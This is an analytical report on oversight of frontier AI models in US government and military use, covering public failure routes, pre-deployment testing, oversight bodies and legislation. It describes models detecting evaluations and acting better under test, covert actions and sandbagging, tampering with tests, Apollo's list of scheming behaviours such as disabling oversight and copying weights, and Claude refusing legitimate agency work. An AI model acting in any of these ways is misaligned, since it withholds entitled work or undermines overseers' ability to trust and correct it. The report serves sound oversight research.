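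Civilian agencies lost Claude much more abruptly than the military did. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic. The National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause any work it was funding that used Claude.

An employee of the Food and Drug Administration told NOTUS that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was by far the agency's most useful AI tool and that nothing else could replace it for serious scientific work. The agency had spent a year teaching reviewers to write prompts, and the employee expected the ban to wipe out 18 months of effort. This prediction doesn't show that the replacements make more mistakes. But people who use one model for a year also learn where it tends to go wrong, and much of that knowledge no longer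 applies when their agency switches to another.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal, has attracted more complaints than any classified system. Many of the complaints in *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, published by the special operations association SOAA, first appeared in DefenseScoop. A pop-up message announced the portal, and a senior Army official said some staff wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. The Pentagon had promised free training, but users said in December 2025 that they had received none. A defence official thought NIPRGPT, an older Pentagon chatbot, could do more than the new portal. About 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT, and the department shut it down at the end of December.

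Some complaints continued into September 2026. The official who told Vincent that Claude worked much faster at home also said that users could not connect other programs to GenAI.mil or have it work inside an email inbox. The shortage of training had eased somewhat by then. In July, a GenAI.mil task force was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents.

None of these complaints is about a particular wrong answer, although the portal must have produced many. Most people probably correct the mistakes they notice without reporting them. An officer who finds a wrong rate on a travel form will fix it and send the form in, and neither the Pentagon nor the developer will hear about it.

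### How each case reached the public

The table groups the cases by how outsiders learned of them. "Leak" includes anonymous interviews, even those that revealed nothing secret.

| Route | Case | What failed | Who noticed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | CDC refusals | Commercial Claude refused some prompts | Presumably CDC staff | Anthropic and its partners adapted Claude's use to the agency's work |
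| Leak | Claude in the Venezuela raid | No reported error | Nobody, on the public evidence | No known repair; the contract dispute got worse |
| Leak | Loss of Claude at the Food and Drug Administration | Staff lost a tool they preferred | The staff | They still had ChatGPT and Gemini |
| Leak | GenAI.mil complaints | Poor introduction, missing training and features | Users | More training by July 2026 |
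| Visible physical harm, followed by leaks | Minab | Old data and bypassed warnings; a model's part is unknown | One analyst years earlier, and many people afterwards | Dozens of changes to Maven; inquiry unpublished in late October |
| Congressional question | Whether Maven picked the school | Unknown | Members of Congress asked after press reports | No published findings by late October |
| Official or company disclosure | Ordinary Claude's refusals of classified material | Claude refused legitimate work | Government customers | Anthropic built Claude Gov to refuse less |

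Each route tends to reveal certain kinds of failure. People in a lawsuit disclose what helps their case, which is why the CDC refusals came out and why the public learned that Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts. Officials who leak usually want to assign blame, avoid it, or complain about something that wastes their time, and they would seldom risk their jobs to report a slightly misleading summary.

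Official disclosure tends to favour successes. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, praised AI tools that sift vast amounts of data in seconds, according to SOAA. He was much more guarded in his later testimony about Minab, saying only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Anthropic publicised the refusals that led to Claude Gov because it had a better product to announce.

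Members of Congress have asked the most direct questions and received few answers. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target. In July, about two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account of what happened. The independent investigator had submitted a first version of the report in April, but Cohen reported that lawmakers still had not seen it. A US official said the report was delayed because the failures went back years and needed further examination.

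Physical harm is the hardest thing to hide. After the missile strike in Minab, one of the American military's deadliest mistakes in decades, journalists and independent investigators studied videos and missile fragments. The United States was the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks, so investigators could work out whose missile it was while President Trump was still blaming Iran. But missile fragments don't reveal whether software helped choose a target. After eight months of attention from the press, Congress and the United Nations, the public still doesn't know whether a language model played any part in the strike.

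Outside investigators can also look for patterns across many strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines early military AI used in Somalia before the Pentagon had frontier language models, and finds no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Such studies can show whether a promised benefit appeared, but they may come years later. A rise in harm after a system arrives also doesn't prove the system caused it, since the fighting may have changed at the same time.

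### Failures that may leave no public trace

The known cases are therefore mostly refusals, inconveniences and disputes, along with one visible disaster. They became known because people could recognise them and had a reason to talk about them, so they may not be the most common failures in government use.

A subtly wrong summary usually lacks both features. Even if events later contradict it, investigators would have to find the summary, recover the original and compare the two before they could say the model had made a mistake.

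Misaligned conduct is even less likely to become public, and none of the accounts above describes a model deliberately working against its users on a classified network. Even a complete absence of public reports would be weak evidence that this has never happened. The strength of that evidence depends on *d*, the chance that such conduct would have become public by now if it had occurred. Someone who initially puts the probability that it has occurred at 50% should revise it to (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*) if there are no public reports.

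For something like a strike on a school, *d* might be 95%, and silence would lower the estimate to about 5%. For a model that tampers with a test so that its code appears to work, *d* might be only 5%, and silence would lower the estimate only to about 49%. Both values are guesses, but the lower one seems closer to the truth for misaligned conduct, because the work looks good, the records are secret, and an analyst who became suspicious could not publish the evidence.

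Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real companies' systems only when another developer's disclosure prompted it to search its test records. On a classified network, only the agency and people it authorises can carry out such a search.

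## Whether government testing and oversight replace outside scrutiny

Agencies look for faults before their staff start using a model. Testers examine each new version of Claude before the Pentagon approves it, and several official bodies have the right to inspect what the department does afterwards. Staff at these bodies can hold clearances, so they can read material that no journalist or academic will see. But their right to inspect does little good unless they use it, and tests mostly catch the faults that their designers thought to look for.

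### How testers check a model before approval

Before each new Claude model goes onto military systems, cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and their own evaluations, according to undisputed sworn evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with human answers and with baselines, presumably the results of earlier models.

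Using the previous model as a baseline shows whether a new model is worse, but it won't reveal a fault that both share. Comparing the new model's answers with human answers can reveal a shared fault if the human answers are correct, but those are expensive to produce. Testers must read a 300-page file to properly grade a summary of it, so they have a reason to prefer short questions with known answers, which are less like the work analysts give a model.

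Lin's order doesn't give the number of prompts, the pass mark or any test results, and it covers only Anthropic's models. The Pentagon may well test ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the same way, but there is no comparable sworn account of those tests.

Security approval is a separate requirement. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, authorised Claude for data up to level 5. These reviews mainly establish that a system protects its data, so a model that mistranslated one sentence in ten could still pass.

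### What a clean test proves

The rule that gave 30,000 trials for Khlaaf's strictest safety level also implies that a model with no failures on *n* independent prompts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A model with that failure rate would pass all *n* prompts with probability (1 − 3/*n*)^*n*, which is about e^(−3), or 5%.

If a model passes all 10,000 test prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. An agency that sends it a million requests a week could be getting 300 bad answers. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that.

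The bound also gets looser very quickly when the test is less than ideal:

- If only 200 of the 10,000 prompts involve a rare dialect, the bound for that dialect is 3/200, or 1.5%.
- If testers wrote 100 questions and reworded each one 100 times, they have something closer to 100 independent trials, and the bound could be nearly 3%.
- If graders miss nine out of ten plausible errors, the bound rises tenfold, to 3 in 1,000.

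The last of these probably matters most, because a grader who doesn't speak the dialect will pass a fluent mistranslation in a test, just as an analyst who doesn't speak it would at work.

Public use provides far more trials than official testing, but almost no users compare the answers they get with correct ones. An illustrative public that sends ten billion requests a week would send ten thousand prompts in less than a second. For a known task with known answers, official testers can still learn more from a few thousand prompts than a developer could from a year of complaints, but they have no such advantage in finding faults that nobody has thought of.

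### Models that behave better under test

The calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Recent models can often tell the difference. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues showed language models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify which were tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. People scored 0.92.

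Recognising a test can also change what a model does. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an attempt to train o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its user or failing a test on purpose. The rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But statements that someone was probably evaluating the model also became more common in its reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited that reasoning to describe a test, and more common when they edited it to describe real use. Some of the improvement was therefore probably due to the model recognising that it was being tested.

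This mainly makes misaligned conduct harder to find. A model that misreads negatives in some dialect will do so whether or not it detects a test. A model that cheats when it predicts it won't be caught may pass every official evaluation and still cheat in deployment.

Agencies have a supply of genuine requests, which most outside testers lack. If an office keeps its records, testers can replay last month's questions on a new model, and the model would have few clues that the work was no longer live. Replaying requests works well for translation and summaries but less well for agents, because the files, programs and people they deal with have to respond to whatever the new model does.

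### Apollo's proposals for national security testing

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, which Apollo Research staff wrote in October 2025, sets out a fuller programme. Testers would look for eight kinds of behaviour: disabling oversight, copying the model's own weights elsewhere, deliberately underperforming, sabotaging a task, secretly passing information to outsiders, gaming a score, secretly gaining access to restricted tools, and lying. They would also run "control evaluations" to check whether the agency's safeguards would stop a model that was working against its users.

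Testing would begin in a controlled environment and move to realistic conditions in stages, starting with unclassified data, low stakes and few permissions. If testers saw something worrying under realistic conditions, they would return the model to the controlled environment for closer inspection. This would restore some of the gradual trial that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on and that the first classified users did not get.

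Officials would also have to write down in advance which results they would accept. This small procedural step may be the most useful of the proposals, because an official who has promised a launch date will find it much easier to call a bad result tolerable if nobody has agreed beforehand what counts as bad.

Until new guidance exists, Apollo suggests using the contracts to require the tests. The Pentagon made its agreements with four AI companies in June and July 2025 under an authority for prototypes, which leaves most terms open to negotiation. It could make a later production contract conditional on passing the tests. This would be quick because it needs no new rule, but it would work only if the Pentagon were willing to reject a model its staff already like.

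Apollo's business includes testing models for scheming, so it has an interest in agencies wanting more such tests. In its paper, though, Apollo compares the tests to a background check, which looks for reasons to distrust someone, and says that no existing evaluation can guarantee a model's reliability. The suite would also not address unintentional errors such as the mistranslation. A staged process with repeat visits to the laboratory seems hard to fit into 30 days.

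### Who may examine a model after approval

| Overseer | What it may see | Frontier models examined | Relevant findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's operational test office | Test plans and results for weapon programmes on its list, including some secret ones | None known | None on a frontier model |
| Pentagon's inspector general | Nearly all the department's records, unless the secretary blocks an inquiry | None known | A 2022 review of contracts for Project Maven, the forerunner of Maven |
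| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Most agency records, with less access to intelligence work | None known | In 2023, no department-wide guidance on buying AI; in 2026, an overstretched test office |
| Congress's intelligence committees | What agencies report and what members think to request | Unknown, since they would do it behind closed doors | None published |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models that developers submit voluntarily, and any public model | Several, but none known in classified use | Security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, among others |
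| Whistleblower channels | Whatever the person reporting has seen | None known | None published |

The operational test office is the closest thing the Pentagon has to an independent examiner. Its head, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees how the armed services test their weapons and reports to Congress as well as the defence secretary. CBS News reported in 2025 that the office covered every major acquisition programme and was evaluating more than 230 systems.

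In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing-oversight office to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members (Defense One, *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025). Former officials told Defense One that the cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. Hegseth said the cut would save $300 million a year. Two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, called it "dangerous" (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office*, 2025).

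Congress's auditors have since found evidence that supports the critics. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), staff of the test office say they have taken on more programmes, some in fields they don't know. The office had 173 programmes on its list and 45 people, or almost four programmes each even if all 45 worked only on oversight. Staff told GAO that the armed services were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Stopping a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure rooms made classified programmes harder to oversee.

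GAO looked at weapons, and a language model on a classified network may not be on DOT&E's oversight list. In its covering letter, GAO asks whether Congress needs to explicitly require DOT&E to oversee classified programmes and others that are not major acquisitions. Frontier models would often fit that description. DOT&E also seems aware of a skills shortage. In its fiscal 2025 report, it called on the department to recruit, train and keep test staff who understand AI.

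The cut matters partly because the office publishes an annual report. William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the press picks up the report and Congress then pays attention. This is a kind of public feedback on equipment the public can't use. It covers only what the office has examined and may publish, and since the report for 2021 the office has put some findings in an edition the public can't read.

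Inspectors general have wider powers. The Pentagon's can demand almost any document in the department, and its investigators can question military personnel and suppliers. By law the defence secretary may stop an inquiry into sensitive operations or intelligence, but must explain the decision to Congress. The independence of inspectors general has looked less secure since January 2025, when President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. Their reviews of AI have dealt mainly with management. The 2022 report on Project Maven, for example, examined how officials supervised contractors, and would not have revealed how often the software misidentified objects.

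GAO has the broadest remit but weaker access to core intelligence work, where access would matter most here. A 2011 directive steers questions about that work, including analysis, away from GAO and towards the intelligence committees. Those committees have the right to be "fully and currently informed", and their staff hold clearances, but they mostly rely on agencies to tell them what happened. An agency can't report an error it hasn't noticed, and few congressional offices employ anyone who could test a model independently.

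The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, employs specialists who test frontier models, and developers give them access to some models before release. In 2025 its staff found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could together have let an attacker take control of the system. OpenAI fixed them within one working day. Government testing worked very well in this case, but the staff were examining a commercial product that its developer could change quickly.

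CAISI's place in national security work has become less certain. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the Biden administration had sent frontier models to CAISI's parent body for voluntary testing, whereas President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 moves testing into the security agencies. The White House did not address that memorandum to the commerce secretary. Testers inside the agencies can use real classified tasks, which CAISI's testers usually couldn't, but they also work for the organisations that want the models approved.

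An employee who finds a fault and can't get it fixed can go to an inspector general or, by following set procedures, to Congress. For intelligence staff, the law protects reports of an "urgent concern", which roughly means a serious or flagrant problem and excludes differences of opinion about policy. Someone who discovered illegal surveillance would have a stronger case than the linguist with the mishandled dialect, because a fault that spoils one translation in 500 isn't obviously flagrant. Senior officials can also obstruct a complaint. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld one from Congress for weeks after the inspector general had judged it urgent.

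### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

The most complete rules for this kind of AI lasted about 19 months. President Biden signed them on 24 October 2024 as the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, also known as NSM-25. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes a document of nearly 40 pages. A companion framework banned some uses of AI. For "high-impact" uses, it required realistic testing before deployment, monitoring afterwards and a way for staff to report unsafe behaviour. Agencies also had to keep an annual inventory of those uses. Little of this would have reached the public, but an inspector could have used the inventory as a starting point.

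NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, rescinds Biden's NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says NSM-25 was outdated and burdened adoption with ideological mandates. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls NSPM-11's treatment of constitutional rights "lip service".

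Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, told the Council on Foreign Relations that he sees more continuity than change in the policy itself but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. Both points seem fair. NSPM-11 requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, defining "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. Nguyen reads the standard as covering the whole life of a system, from testing before use to cutting it off when it fails, and adds that the value of any standard is limited by the means available to verify it.

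Most of those means did not yet exist when Trump signed. The White House gave officials until 3 September to issue a policy on AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, and until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing. Officials were also to plan an AI test range, if Congress pays for one, and to start exchanges of data and models that several secure networks could use. Such exchanges could help people share lessons between compartments, which is hard now. Even if officials meet the deadlines, outsiders may not learn much, because the test methods may be classified and the White House reviews even the unclassified ones before publication.

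### Exemptions from civilian rules

Civilian agencies must follow M-25-21, a memorandum the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Before using AI in high-impact decisions, they must test it and assess its effects. Once it is in use, they must monitor it and, where appropriate, seek feedback from users and the public. They also publish an inventory of their AI uses.

These rules do not cover AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work and for commanding forces. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are also exempt from listing individual uses, so even GenAI.mil's help with travel forms can stay off the public inventory. The new policy under NSPM-11 should match M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate", which lets officials drop the parts about the public.

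The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap because it excludes AI systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. A developer that sells its public model in the EU still has duties for that model, including reporting serious incidents if the model is among the most capable. Meeting those duties could reveal a fault that the public and government versions share, but the Act would not cover a fault that exists only in the government version.

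A third arrangement is early government access. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before the public. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare. If officials used the full period and the Pentagon then took its full 30 days to deploy, testers would have a model for 60 days before soldiers relied on it, an improvement on 30. But the government would get the version meant for the public, before any tuning for government use, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

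### The defence acts for 2026 and 2027

Congress writes most of its rules for military AI into the annual defence authorisation act. The 2026 act has a subtitle on AI (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026), but its most relevant sections concern intelligence. According to Lawfare, section 6602 requires each intelligence agency to track the safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness of its AI systems, including those it buys, and section 6603 requires testing standards that vary with risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied on the act, adds in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that agencies must document each system's capabilities and limitations and keep testing it.

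For the Pentagon, the Institute for Law & AI lists a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models among the act's important provisions. The act also created a committee of senior officials to consider the military effects of much more advanced AI, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). A diligent agency could use these sensible duties to build much of what NSM-25 had asked for. But they mostly require officials to keep records for other officials, so the public will have trouble telling whether an agency is diligent or only completing the paperwork.

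The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the draft its technology subcommittee put forward in May 2026, would set up a programme to report, track and repair AI failures at the Pentagon. It is the clearest attempt so far to make the Pentagon record such failures itself. Incidents would include unintended harm, a system operating outside its approved limits, and a material loss of performance. They would also include events that could have caused significant harm but didn't, the kind of near miss that the Navy's reactor crews learn from.

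Service members, civilians and contractors "at any tier" could report in good faith without punishment, so both an analyst and a Palantir engineer could use the scheme. For some incidents, the Pentagon would have to write a correction plan and confirm that it had carried out any measures in it before it continued using the system. Each year from 2027 to 2031, defence committees would get an unclassified report with the number of incidents and the main trends. If Congress released it, the public would have its first count of AI failures in the American military.

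One wrong translation probably wouldn't qualify as an incident, because it is hard to call that a material loss of performance. But the draft also covers a "systemic issue" that could affect a mission, and a linguist could report a recurring mistake under that heading if she noticed it.

The same draft would write the 30-day target into law as an objective for the department's shared AI platforms and require a registry of each model's versions and performance on them. The registry would make it much easier to work out which publicly known faults an installed copy might share. But the section leaves out single-mission platforms, which may include some of the most sensitive ones.

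On 2 June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a stricter proposal, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Before the Pentagon could use AI for purposes such as supporting lethal targeting, a very senior official would have to confirm realistic testing, adequate records and continuous monitoring. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice. Developers of frontier models would have 72 hours to report theft of weights or tampering with training data, and seven days to report worrying behaviour such as deception or unauthorised action.

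The reporting rules in the U.S. Senate bill would help with faults that a developer finds in its public or internal models, since the Pentagon would learn of them while still running its own copy. They would help less with faults that the Pentagon finds. Reports go from the company to the Pentagon and then to Congress, and nothing in the bill's reporting section requires the Pentagon to share its findings with the people who could retrain the model.

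None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. Congress was still working on the 2027 act, and negotiators could still change or drop the reporting scheme. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the act, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to add safeguards.

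### How the system compares with closed institutions that learned

Government testing and oversight can replace a good part of what outsiders do at the last step of correction, which is checking that a repaired model works. So far, they are a poor substitute for outsiders in noticing unexpected faults. No overseer is known to have examined a frontier model in classified use, and the overseer with the most relevant expertise has no clear role there.

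The largest difference from the Navy's reactor programme is authority. That programme's director can overrule a captain, while the Pentagon's test office advises and reports, with half its former staff. Hegseth's board can waive any testing requirement that isn't in a statute, so it matters whether Congress puts a requirement into law. NSPM-11 leaves responsibility with commanders and agency heads, which is right for the use of force, but they also have deadlines to meet.

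Other conditions would be easier to meet. The House draft would protect people who report faults and require the Pentagon to carry out any planned repairs before it keeps using some systems. At least one kind of record, Claude Gov's risk scores, is already accumulating. An agency could also bring in an outside evaluator, as Anthropic did with METR, without waiting for legislation.

The speed at which models change is harder to deal with. Evidence about a reactor design accumulates over decades, but ten thousand clean answers from one model are weak evidence about its replacement. Testers who receive a new model every few months have to start collecting evidence again each time. They can reuse their questions, though, and secrecy gives them an advantage over public testers. Published test questions often end up in developers' training data, which inflates the scores of later models, but questions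 that have never left a classified network are unlikely to appear there. That advantage would shrink if developers began training models on the same classified files from which testers draw their questions.
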